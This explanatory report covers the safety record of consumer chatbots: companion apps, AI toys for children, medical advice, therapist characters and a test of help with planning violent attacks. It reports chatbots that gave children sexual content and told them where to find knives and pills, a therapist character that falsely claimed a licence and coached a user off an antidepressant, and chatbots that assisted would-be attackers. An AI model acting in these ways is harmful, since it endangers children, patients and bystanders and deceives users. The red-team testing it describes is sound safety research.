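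The most important outcome is the teenagers' well-being after the closure, but the only evidence on it is individual accounts. *Disrupted Companionship* cites research that found the loss highly distressing for some users. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, teenagers asked for time to adjust and for alternatives. One wrote that many used the apps for comfort and creativity, and another recommended sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material.

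But such a block has to work. Another teenager in the same study told a chatbot that they were under age, and it continued the role-play with sexual language and unwanted touching. The MIRROR-Eval results suggest that safeguards for suicidal users were also unreliable in mid-2026. The company couldn't make the chats safe, so closing them was defensible. The evidence of distress is a better argument for phasing them out gradually, with support, than for leaving children in the product. The company could have tested this by surveying the same teenagers before the closure and three months later, and it was well placed to do so.

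### Meta's rules and the Novi investigation

Meta's internal rules for its chatbots described "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child as acceptable, according to parts of the document that Reuters published in August 2025. The rules did prohibit describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Staff from Meta's legal, policy and engineering teams had approved the document.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Later that month, it said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm, suicide and eating disorders with them. In January 2026, it said it would temporarily stop teenagers from using its AI characters while it prepared a version with parental controls. Testing only whether a chatbot breaks its developer's rules is insufficient, because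 a chatbot that flirted with a 14-year-old might have passed a test based on the standards in Meta's document.

In January 2026, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Novi, which provides an AI companion service, uses effective age checks to keep children away from pornographic content. This issue is narrower than the harms alleged against Character.AI. Private, non-sexual chatbot conversations can fall outside the Online Safety Act, so even a clear win for Ofcom would leave most of the risks of companion chatbots unaddressed.

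### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would wind down the platform if it found no suitable buyer. But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs. Monthly advertising revenue also grew fivefold between July 2025 and August 2026, even though the company closed the platform to minors during that period.

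Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its app, brand and AI models with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash at $24.7 million and reports that the deal includes 21 million user accounts. Disney separately won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, and certain legal claims, for $20 million.

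The accounts contain some of the most private material a consumer app can hold. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general tried to block the sale over children's privacy. A judge allowed the bid to open the auction only if Character.AI revealed who was behind it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. A court hearing on the sale is due in December.

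The sale also gives a new owner control over whether the platform stays closed to minors. Character.AI adopted that safeguard as company policy, and many of the new state laws restrict companion chatbots for children without banning them. Character.AI's chief executive says the buyer is committed to upholding the platform's safety standards, but a buyer that needs more advertising revenue would have a reason to readmit teenagers.

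## AI toys built on general chatbots

AI toys are dolls, stuffed animals and small robots that use a chatbot to talk with children. Their makers are typically downstream developers, meaning that they build the toys on a commercially available model. NYPIRG's *Toyland Report 2025* (2025) contrasts these toys with Mattel's Hello Barbie of 2015, which matched a child's words to one of thousands of prewritten lines. A chatbot composes a new answer to each question, so nobody can check all of its lines before the toy goes on sale.

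*Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), a study of children playing with AI toys, notes that the toys inherit the faults of the models behind adult chatbots, including inaccuracy and inappropriate content. Young children may also be more inclined to trust what a toy tells them. Children aged five and under cannot reliably distinguish AI from real people, according to the *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families.

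### Who controls which safeguard

The model maker and the toy maker each control some of the safeguards.

| Safeguard | Who controls it | How it can fail in a toy |
|---|---|---|
| Usage rules and account suspension | Model maker | The model maker may not know that a customer sells toys |
| Refusal training | Model maker | It mainly suits adults, who have good reasons to ask about matches or sex |
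| Choice of model | Toy maker | The default may be an old or permissive model |
| Character prompt | Toy maker | It may omit the child's age, or lose influence in a long conversation |
| Filters on questions and answers | Toy maker | They may miss a topic or not exist |
| Session length | Toy maker | A long session gives other safeguards more chances to fail |
| Age setting | Toy maker | A toy advertised for three-year-olds may have an official age of 16 or over |
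| Recordings and photographs | Toy maker, then any company that receives them | A privacy setting may not work |

A model maker's age limit can go unenforced when a toy company builds on its model. ChatGPT's terms require users to be at least 13, but a child with a talking bear uses the toy company's account with the model maker, not a ChatGPT account. Da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that opening such an account takes little more than an email address and a credit card. The article describes a March 2026 report in which the U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), a consumer group, found more than 20 toys running on OpenAI's models. PIRG's researchers also built their own teddy-bear chatbots in 15 minutes.

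A toy maker can improve the model's answers by saying in the character prompt that the user is a child. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested models on realistic questions from children aged 7 to 11 and used another AI model to score the answers. Hints that the speaker was a child raised safety scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, and stating the age raised them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%. Adding this information costs the toy maker almost nothing, but the wide ranges suggest that it isn't enough on its own.

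### PIRG's tests of the Kumma bear

PIRG tested four AI toys for its 2025 survey: Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from Singapore-based FoloToy; Miko 3, a robot; Robot MINI, from Little Learners; and Grok, a rocket from Curio that has no connection with xAI's chatbot of the same name. Kumma's default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Kumma did worst. It told the researchers where in a home to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, and explained how to light a match. It also discussed sex explicitly. Combs (2025) reports that some of these discussions came in conversations of more than ten minutes, and AFP reports that the bear went into more graphic detail in conversations lasting up to an hour. Kumma also brought up sexual ideas that the researchers had not mentioned.

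Kumma's safeguards also failed without a long conversation. When the researchers named one sexual topic, Kumma immediately explained it and asked about their preferences. A competent filter that checks each message separately should have stopped that exchange. Gradual drift over an hour is harder to catch because each message may seem only slightly worse than the one before. A toy therefore also needs a filter that checks the whole conversation, or a limit on session length.

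The household advice seems more likely to injure a child than the sexual content, which got much of the attention. A child might well ask a bear where the matches are, but few five-year-olds would start the sexual conversations that the researchers did. PIRG's tests can't show how often children ask such questions or whether anyone has been hurt. In those tests, the toy gave dangerous instructions to researchers, although the OECD's incident database entry, *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), says that it gave them to children.

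### The suspension and Kumma's return

OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG published its findings in November 2025, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, a December 2025 news article. OpenAI said FoloToy had violated its policies. FoloToy stopped selling Kumma and then its other AI toys. In a statement quoted in OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children*, FoloToy promised an audit of its model's safety, content filters, data protection and safeguards for children.

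Kumma was back on sale after about a week. AFP, citing FoloToy's website, reported that the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. But Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that OpenAI seemed to have let FoloToy use its models again. Particle's news digest *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows* adds that the bear's online portal listed versions of GPT-5.1, though neither company had confirmed that access was restored. Both accounts could be true if FoloToy offered a choice of models.

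In December 2025, PIRG found that the bear no longer explained how to light matches or discussed the sexual topics from the earlier test. When PIRG tested the bear again for its 2026 survey, it cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). FoloToy had changed its filters and apparently its model at about the same time, so the retests can't show which change helped.

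### Tests of other toys in 2026

In January 2026, Common Sense Media published its tests of a plush alien called Grem, a stuffed dinosaur called Bondu and Miko 3. Its researchers set up accounts for children aged 6 to 13, then asked the toys prepared questions and played freely with them. They judged 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children, including content about self-harm, drugs and risky behaviour.

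Common Sense Media compares this figure with its poll of parents, in which only 4% of those whose children used AI toys said that a toy had said something inappropriate. It concludes that the true rate is much higher. But the 27% is a share of outputs and the 4% is a share of parents, so the two can't be compared directly. If 27% of replies in ordinary play were unsuitable, and each reply carried the same independent risk, the chance of hearing ten replies without a bad one would be

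0.73¹⁰ ≈ 0.04

so about 96% of children would hear something unsuitable within ten replies. Parents probably miss a lot, and a third of those in the poll weren't sure whether it had happened. Even so, the 27% probably reflects the difficult questions that the testers asked more than a typical afternoon with the toy.

PIRG's 2026 survey covered seven toys. Daily Voice reports that two of them, a $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs and a plastic bunny from Alilo, discussed sex explicitly and listed places to find knives in a home. Their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. Alilo markets its bunny for children as young as three. It had also failed PIRG's test in December 2025, when the company said it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed" review.

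The survey also found privacy failures. Curio's rocket and a robotic pet from Ropet listened to nearby conversations whenever the toys were switched on. The Ropet pet also took photographs of a researcher while its "Minor Mode" was on, although the company says this mode prevents photography.

Miko 3 did better. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that the toy protested less often than in earlier tests when researchers ended a conversation, and that parents can switch off its chatbot. Miko says that PIRG named it the platform with the most consistent safeguards, and that it outperforms leading general-purpose models on its own child-safety tests. Common Sense Media nevertheless rated the risk from AI toys, including Miko 3, as unacceptable. This is compatible with PIRG's findings, because Common Sense Media also objected to data collection and to features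 that encourage emotional attachment, which a filter for sexual content would not affect. Curio, which makes Grem, told Education Week that it puts parents' permission and control at the centre of its products (*‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, 2026).

NBC News found another kind of failure in November 2026. *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how a plush cat from Contixo, advertised for children from the age of three, gave graphic accounts of historical atrocities. Much of this was the sort of material found in a history book. A model that refused to discuss genocide would be useless to adult students, so refusal training is a poor safeguard here, and the toy maker has to add the restriction.

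Common Sense Media has since retested the most popular chatbot toys. Jenny Radesky, who contributed to its report, says in Marketplace's *Some AI toys may be unsafe for kids, report finds* (2026) that the report found the toys' sycophantic features harmful to child development.

These tests are too small to show how common the failures are. PIRG's seven toys weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, two failures would be consistent with a failure rate anywhere from about 4% to 71% across the market (the 95% confidence interval). Child-safety groups counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site alone. The tests are also short, since even an hour-long conversation with Kumma is brief compared with the months or years a child may keep a toy.

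### Whether OpenAI's enforcement worked

Losing access to its AI model probably led FoloToy to make its Kumma bear safer. The company stopped selling the bear and changed it, and the bear's safeguards still worked a year later. Bad publicity would also have put pressure on FoloToy, but Alilo had bad publicity too, and its bunny failed twice. Daily Voice doesn't mention Alilo having its model access suspended. Two toys are weak evidence, but the comparison suggests that losing access to a model may make a company act when bad publicity alone does not.

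Unlike a ban on sales, a suspension can affect toys that families already own, because the toys need an online model to talk. The effect may not last long if the toy maker can connect them to another company's model, as FoloToy appears to have quickly done with Coze.

OpenAI's enforcement looks much weaker across the market. It acted against FoloToy only after an outside group bought the bear and published the results, and four months later PIRG still found more than 20 toys using OpenAI's models. *Изнасилования, массовые казни и возрастной ценз от трех лет* (Antipov, 2026) describes the Contixo cat as another ChatGPT toy. If that is right, a toy with serious failures that used OpenAI's technology was on sale a year after the FoloToy suspension.

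R.J. Cross, PIRG's lead researcher, argues that AI companies declare their chatbots unsuitable for children but let "unvetted third parties" put them into toys and leave those parties to make them safe. The criticism seems fair. The toy maker knows its customers best and should be responsible for filters and age settings, but the model maker can ask new customers whether their products are for children, require test results, and check traffic for accounts whose users sound like small children. These checks would cost money and miss some dishonest developers, but they wouldn't depend on a consumer group happening to buy and test an unsafe toy.

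### Shop removals and sales bans

Retailers acted before the new state laws took effect. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove the Contixo cat from their websites after NBC News contacted them. Walmart says it blocks children's AI toys that don't meet its certification requirements, but those controls evidently hadn't blocked the cat. On 23 November, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys until independent tests showed they were safe.

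Amazon had removed most AI toys aimed at children by 2 December, according to Fairplay, a children's advocacy group quoted in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026). Brands now need Amazon's approval and must meet additional safety and privacy requirements. Giella reports that the removals included toys from Miko, which had relatively good safeguards, as well as Alilo, which had failed twice. Whether the approval process will reward better safeguards depends on what Amazon tests, and Fairplay has asked Amazon to make the process transparent. Fairplay said that eBay had not taken similar action.

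California and New York have gone further with temporary bans, and a bill in Pennsylvania's House proposes one lasting three years.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Length of ban | Four years | Five years |
| Toys covered | Certain companion chatbot toys designed for children under 16 | Certain chatbot toys intended for children aged 12 and under |
| Activities banned | Manufacture and sale | Manufacture, distribution and sale |
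| Start | 1 January 2027 | 22 February 2027 |

Common Sense Media found toys labelled for ages 13 and over whose advertising showed children aged three to eight. If New York judged a toy by its label, its maker could avoid the ban by printing a higher age on the box. California's age limit of 16 makes that harder, though some Amazon listings already gave ages of 16 to 18 for toys promoted to much younger children.

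A ban also keeps out toys that might be useful. Common Sense Media acknowledges that AI toys can encourage curiosity and tell personalised stories, and that better-designed ones could in theory support children's development. But it found no evidence that current AI toys teach better than traditional toys or parents do, so a delay of a few years seems a small loss. Steve Padilla, the state senator who introduced California's ban, says the pause is meant to give the state time to apply consumer-safety standards to the technology in toys.

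Those standards will be harder to write than the existing ones for materials. American law limits lead in children's toys to 100 parts per million, which a laboratory can measure in a sample. A chatbot may answer safely many times before it fails, so a regulator would have to set a maximum failure rate and require enough conversations to test it. If a toy's true failure rate is *p* per conversation, the chance that it passes *n* independent conversations without a failure is

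(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 goes wrong, a tester would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure. It is impractical for researchers to hold that many conversations with a toy bear themselves, but software could play the child, as it did when Arif and colleagues tested models. The maker would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, the character prompt or the filters, because an online update can change how a toy behaves after a family has bought it.

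## Health advice without warnings

Early chatbots often responded to medical questions with a disclaimer that the user was talking to an AI, not a doctor. A disclaimer is a weak safeguard because it leaves the rest of the answer unchanged and relies on the user to be careful. Researchers who put the same questions to old and new models found that several leading models had almost stopped giving one by 2025.

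Many people ask a chatbot before they decide whether to get care. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, cites a poll by the health-policy organisation KFF in which 41% of people who used AI for health information gave this as a major reason for using it.

### Disclaimers from 2022 to 2025

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) used 500 questions that people commonly type into search engines and health websites. The questions covered symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results, with 100 on each. In early 2025, the researchers asked each of 17 models every question three times through the API. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not qualified to give medical advice as warnings, so "see your doctor" did not count.

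| Year of the model | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

Disclaimers did decline, but less steadily than it appears from the yearly averages. The 2022 figure covers only GPT-3.5 Turbo, and most of the 2024 figure comes from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. Without that model, the 2024 average would be about 1.3%, so most of the other models released that year had already nearly stopped giving them.

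Disclaimers had never been spread evenly across health topics either. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a wrong answer could poison someone.

The researchers also sent 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs to models that can read images, with questions such as "What does my mammogram mean?" They report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave disclaimers for 68.8% of chest X-rays and about 26% of the other images. Weighting the four 2025 models equally gives an average of about 10%. The fall is clearer at OpenAI, where the May 2024 version of GPT-4o gave disclaimers for 11.7% of mammograms and the November version gave none.

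### Advice to see a doctor

A model can omit the disclaimer and still refer the user to a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) gave four models 227 real patient questions from medical websites in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. Of the 908 replies, 97% included advice to see a professional, at least if the symptoms persisted or got worse. Grok 3 never gave a disclaimer in the tests by Sharma and colleagues, yet 89% of its replies in the 2026 study contained an explicit or urgent referral.

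The models also adjusted their advice to the level of danger. Only 4 of the 160 replies to high-urgency questions lacked an explicit or urgent referral. But most models usually recommended a doctor's visit for minor complaints too, which could send healthy people to crowded clinics.

The largest later count, from November 2026, covers mental health. For *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 cases, each in three versions (as a clinician, a relative and the patient), and collected 35,055 replies from 41 models. An AI grader found that 85% of replies advised consulting a professional and 11% included a disclaimer. The 85% figure may be too high, because human reviewers found such advice in 74% of a sample where the grader found it in 85%. The table gives the rates for some of the models when the patient was asking.

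| Model | Advised seeing a professional | Gave a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |

Twenty-one of the 41 models gave disclaimers in fewer than 2% of their replies. Newer versions of Grok seem to give disclaimers more often than Grok 3 did, although the two studies used different questions.

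Models recommended a consultation in 95% of replies to patients and relatives but in 66% of replies to people who sounded like clinicians. The lower rate makes sense if the user is a clinician, but anyone can write in medical shorthand, and the model has no way to check.

Caution towards patients could also keep them from learning about a treatment they could ask a doctor about. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that American regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what it would recommend, the model suggested the drug in 92% of replies to clinicians, compared with 18% of replies to patients.

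### Why the disclaimer faded

Sharma and colleagues could not establish the cause, because developers don't publish how they produce or remove disclaimers. They suggest that models may prioritize fluent conversation and user engagement over warnings. This could happen without anyone deciding to drop the disclaimers. If the people who rate answers during training dislike repetitive warnings, the model will learn to leave them out, much as GPT-4o learned to flatter.

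A more favourable explanation is that more accurate models need fewer warnings. Across the image models, disclaimers became rarer as diagnostic accuracy rose (a correlation of −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). But newer models are generally more accurate and differ in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that accuracy caused the decline. The researchers report no such correlation for the written questions.

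The 2026 results suggest that how often a model gives disclaimers depends more on company choices than on the model's accuracy. If accuracy determined the rate, models of similar ability should behave alike, but Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern by generation or developer. Qwen 3.5 Plus included disclaimers in 91% of its replies to patients, and the newer Qwen 3.8 Max in 4%.

Specific cautions have survived much better than the general disclaimer. Of 541 replies that mentioned a benzodiazepine (an addictive type of sedative) for anxiety, 539 included a warning about dependence, a time limit or advice that it should not be the first treatment. A patient learns far more from such a caution than from a reminder that the chatbot is not a doctor. The near disappearance of the general disclaimer may therefore matter less than it seems, provided that the specific warnings are correct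 and users act on them.

### Whether disclaimers change decisions

A disclaimer helps users decide which answers to distrust only if it appears more often on bad answers than on good ones. By Bayes' rule,

P(harmful | disclaimer) = P(harmful) × P(disclaimer | harmful) / P(disclaimer)

If a model attaches disclaimers equally often to harmful and harmless answers, a disclaimer doesn't help users tell which kind they have received. DeepSeek R1 came close to this in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*. Across ten invented eye emergencies, the share of its answers with a disclaimer had almost no correlation with the share that could cause harm.

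Evidence is mixed on whether a general warning makes people check everything. Reis and colleagues cite one study in which disclaimers hardly affected how people viewed AI-generated content, and another in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, telling people to stay sceptical and check each piece of AI advice improved their performance in only one of four experiments, none of which used medical tasks.

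Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short medical exchanges with a chatbot. The share who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% across the exchanges with a disclaimer, and from 41% to 88% or 89% across those without one. The wide overlap suggests the disclaimer was not the main influence on their answers. However, the study can't isolate the disclaimer's effect, because the exchanges also differed in illness, accuracy and wording, everyone saw them in the same order, and nobody had to act on the advice.

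The participants trusted inaccurate advice less, by about two points on a seven-point scale, but 36% still accepted inaccurate advice about a headache with disturbed vision. Judging quality may be harder when all the answers are fluent. In a small comparison in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors saw clear differences between three chatbots' answers to patients, while ten laypeople rated them all favourably.

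Repetition may weaken disclaimers further. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that people who see the same warning on every answer stop paying attention to it, and that some may take an admission of possible error as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. The placement of disclaimers matters too. Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that Google gave too little prominence to warnings that the medical advice in its AI search summaries might be wrong.

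### Accurate models and mistaken users

In the randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, chatbots did far better on medical scenarios alone than when members of the public used them. The British participants imagined having the symptoms in a written scenario, then named possible conditions and chose a level of care, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The control group could use whatever they normally would, and mostly used search engines or trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

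The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The two groups chose the right level of care about equally often, but most participants in both chose wrongly. They tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

In transcripts of their conversations with participants, the models named a relevant condition in roughly 69% of cases, well below their score when they had the full scenario. The participants' final answers included one only about half as often. Much of the models' shortfall came from missing information that a doctor would have asked for. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out important details, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those.

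The second drop came after the chatbot had suggested a correct condition. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of them were correct. Users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

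The trial gives reason to doubt that a referral in the text is enough, though it did not test referrals separately. Chatbot users did not rate their situation as significantly more urgent than the control group did, even though GPT-4o, one of the three models, readily sent people to doctors in the test by Reis and colleagues. Real patients may take such advice more seriously than paid volunteers with imaginary symptoms.

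Tests of newer models suggest that part of the problem remains. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), six recent models chose an acceptable level of care in 81.8% of written cases. When the researchers phrased the cases more naturally, the models tended to underestimate the urgency if the description was sparse, and many people in the Oxford trial gave sparse descriptions. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 test on breathing problems, GPT-5.5 did best of three models, but all three underestimated some emergencies and made major safety errors. Neither test involved members of the public making decisions, so the gap between how well today's models perform alone and how well people do when using them is unknown, though a model that asks better questions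 could narrow it considerably.

### Therapist characters on Character.AI

Some chatbots claim to be professionals. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, describes a researcher's conversations with five popular Character.AI characters, four playing therapists and one a psychiatrist. The researcher posed as an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with an antidepressant and the psychiatrist who had prescribed it. Each conversation lasted 100 to 200 messages.

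The characters were cautious at first. When the user first suggested stopping the medication, at the 48th message, one therapist asked about side effects and whether the user had told their doctor. About 15 messages later, it praised the user's bravery. It then gave a schedule for cutting the dose, and when the user mentioned that the psychiatrist favoured the drug, it replied, "Forget the professional advice for a moment." The psychiatrist character resisted for longer but eventually also offered a plan and said the risks were "worth it". Stopping an antidepressant too quickly can cause withdrawal symptoms or bring the depression back.

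Character.AI did display two disclaimers. A notice that the character was not a licensed professional disappeared once the conversation began, but an instruction to treat everything as fiction stayed below the text box. The characters contradicted both. One falsely claimed to have a licence, and all five promised confidentiality, although the company's terms allow it to use and commercialise what people write. A small line of text is unlikely to outweigh what a sympathetic character has told the user over an hour of conversation.

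One tester ran one scenario once with each character and repeatedly brought up wanting to stop the drug, so the results show that the cautions can fail but not how often they do. The larger studies of referrals graded replies to single messages, so they could have missed failures that appear later in a conversation. Character.AI's rules forbade characters that give medical advice, yet the five in the test had logged a combined 18.6 million interactions by mid-January 2026. The company could have found them by searching for "therapist".

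### Illinois's limit on AI therapy

Illinois went beyond the state laws against posing as a licensed professional. Since August 2025, it has forbidden companies to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Professionals may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping notes. The law clearly applies to services that sell AI therapy. It is less clear whether it applies to a general chatbot that someone asks about depression, because the company can say it offers conversation or information.

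Hengesbach and Winters welcome such laws but give no evidence of the Illinois law's effect on harm or on access to support. Access is a serious concern. They cite an estimate of 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider, and a study in which users of a specially designed therapy chatbot reported fewer symptoms of both. A ban on chatbot therapy might take useful help away from these people, unlike a ban on false credentials. Researchers could compare Illinois with neighbouring states before and after the law on how many people use therapy apps, start treatment with a professional or go to hospital in a crisis.

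### Documented injuries

In the clearest published case of injury from chatbot health advice, a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in hospital. Doctors in Seattle described the case in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* in 2025.

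The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so they could not confirm what advice he got or whether it came with a warning. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its reply included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. One sentence warning that bromide is poisonous to eat would probably have helped this man more than a disclaimer that ChatGPT isn't a doctor.

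A single case can't show how common such injuries are, and most would be hard to detect. If someone with a serious illness stays at home because a chatbot reassured them, their hospital records look like those of any other patient who came in late. Hospitals could start to identify these cases by asking patients whether they had consulted a chatbot and, with permission, saving the conversation.

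## Requests for help with violent attacks

When a chatbot helps someone with a shooting or a bombing, it endangers people who never see the conversation, whereas bad health advice mostly injures the person who asked for it. Providers have two main safeguards: the chatbot can refuse to help, and the company can monitor accounts, ban dangerous users and report them to the police.

### The ten-chatbot test

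The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and CNN's investigative unit tested whether AI chatbots refuse to help plan violent attacks, and CCDH published the results in 2026 as *Killer Apps*. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios in November and December 2025. The scenarios were set in the United States and Europe and included school shootings, knife attacks, assassinations of politicians and bombings of synagogues.

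Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes the method. Each scenario had four messages. Two suggested that the user had violence in mind, and two asked for practical help, for example with finding a weapon or a location. The researchers ran everything twice on each chatbot, which gives

18 scenarios × 2 requests × 2 runs × 10 chatbots = 720 replies

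or 72 per chatbot. They counted a reply as assistance if it contained information an attacker could act on. They also recorded whether the chatbot refused and whether it discouraged the user.

Eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their replies. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* gives rates of 100% for the search chatbot Perplexity and 97% for Meta AI. ChatGPT assisted in 61% of its replies, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. The other five were Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI and Replika. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time.

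Claude did best, but it refused only 49 of its 72 requests, or 68%. It discouraged the user in 76% of replies, so it must sometimes have warned the user without fully refusing. All ten products discouraged the user in an average of 12% of replies, so the other nine averaged about 5%.

Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases. In one, a character suggested using a gun against the head of a health insurance company. A notice that a filter had blocked the content appeared only after the user had read the suggestion, so the filter offered little protection.

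With 72 replies per product, ChatGPT's 61% has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points. The test therefore can't rank products with similar scores, but chance can't explain the gap between Meta AI's and Claude's scores.

### Why similar products behaved differently

Many of the requests would look harmless on their own, because people often ask for maps and shops. To refuse them, a model has to connect them with what the user said earlier. In one refusal that Gizmodo quotes, Claude cited the "clear pattern" of the user's questions. ChatGPT and Gemini have broadly similar abilities to Claude, so they could presumably have recognised the pattern too.

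In a presentation for CCDH, Kaun (2026) concludes that guardrails are technically possible and that most companies "just choose not to use them". The test supports the first claim, but the second is harder to establish, since some companies may never have tested for this pattern and others may have worried about refusing too many innocent users. Still, these are decisions about testing and priorities, and they don't excuse a product that helped in nearly every case.

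Snapchat's My AI refused most requests, while ChatGPT assisted with most of them, even though Gizmodo calls My AI a "wrapper" around ChatGPT. If both used the same model, Snapchat's own instructions or filters probably made the difference. A downstream developer can evidently be stricter than the company that supplies its model, the opposite of what happened with the Kumma bear. However, Snapchat may have used a different version of the model, and the test did not isolate the cause.

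Most of the companies said they had already changed their products. Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem, and Microsoft also reported fixes. Google said the researchers had tested an older model and that some of its replies were appropriate. OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" but said it had since improved its detection and refusals. Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers, which do not protect against a user who wants to hurt someone.

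The McGill audit six months later gives some support to Meta's reply, since few of the attacks on Meta AI succeeded. The audit tested other harms with other methods, so it doesn't measure an improvement, but it suggests Meta could have added a stronger safeguard earlier. Google's reply looks weaker, because most of the attacks on Gemini succeeded in the same audit.

### What the test leaves out

The researchers had no intention of hurting anyone, so the test does not show whether answering such requests leads to attacks. Much of the information was probably available through an ordinary search engine. A refusal might delay a determined attacker by only a few minutes. Someone less certain might respond to being challenged, particularly as Claude often added details of crisis services, but the test measured neither effect.

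It also did not measure over-refusal. The researchers wrote the scenarios around would-be attackers, so the results can't show how often Claude would refuse a hunter or a crime novelist who asked similar questions.

Some attackers have used chatbots. Security Management describes a man who asked ChatGPT about explosives before blowing up a vehicle in Las Vegas in January 2025, and a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months refining a manifesto and plan with a chatbot before stabbing three girls that May. Neither case shows whether the attack would have failed without the chatbot.

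### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed two members of her family at home and six people at a secondary school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT almost eight months earlier.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged conversations in which the perpetrator of a mass shooting in British Columbia had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic. OpenAI also uses human investigators for such cases. CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reports that the company considered telling the police but decided against it.

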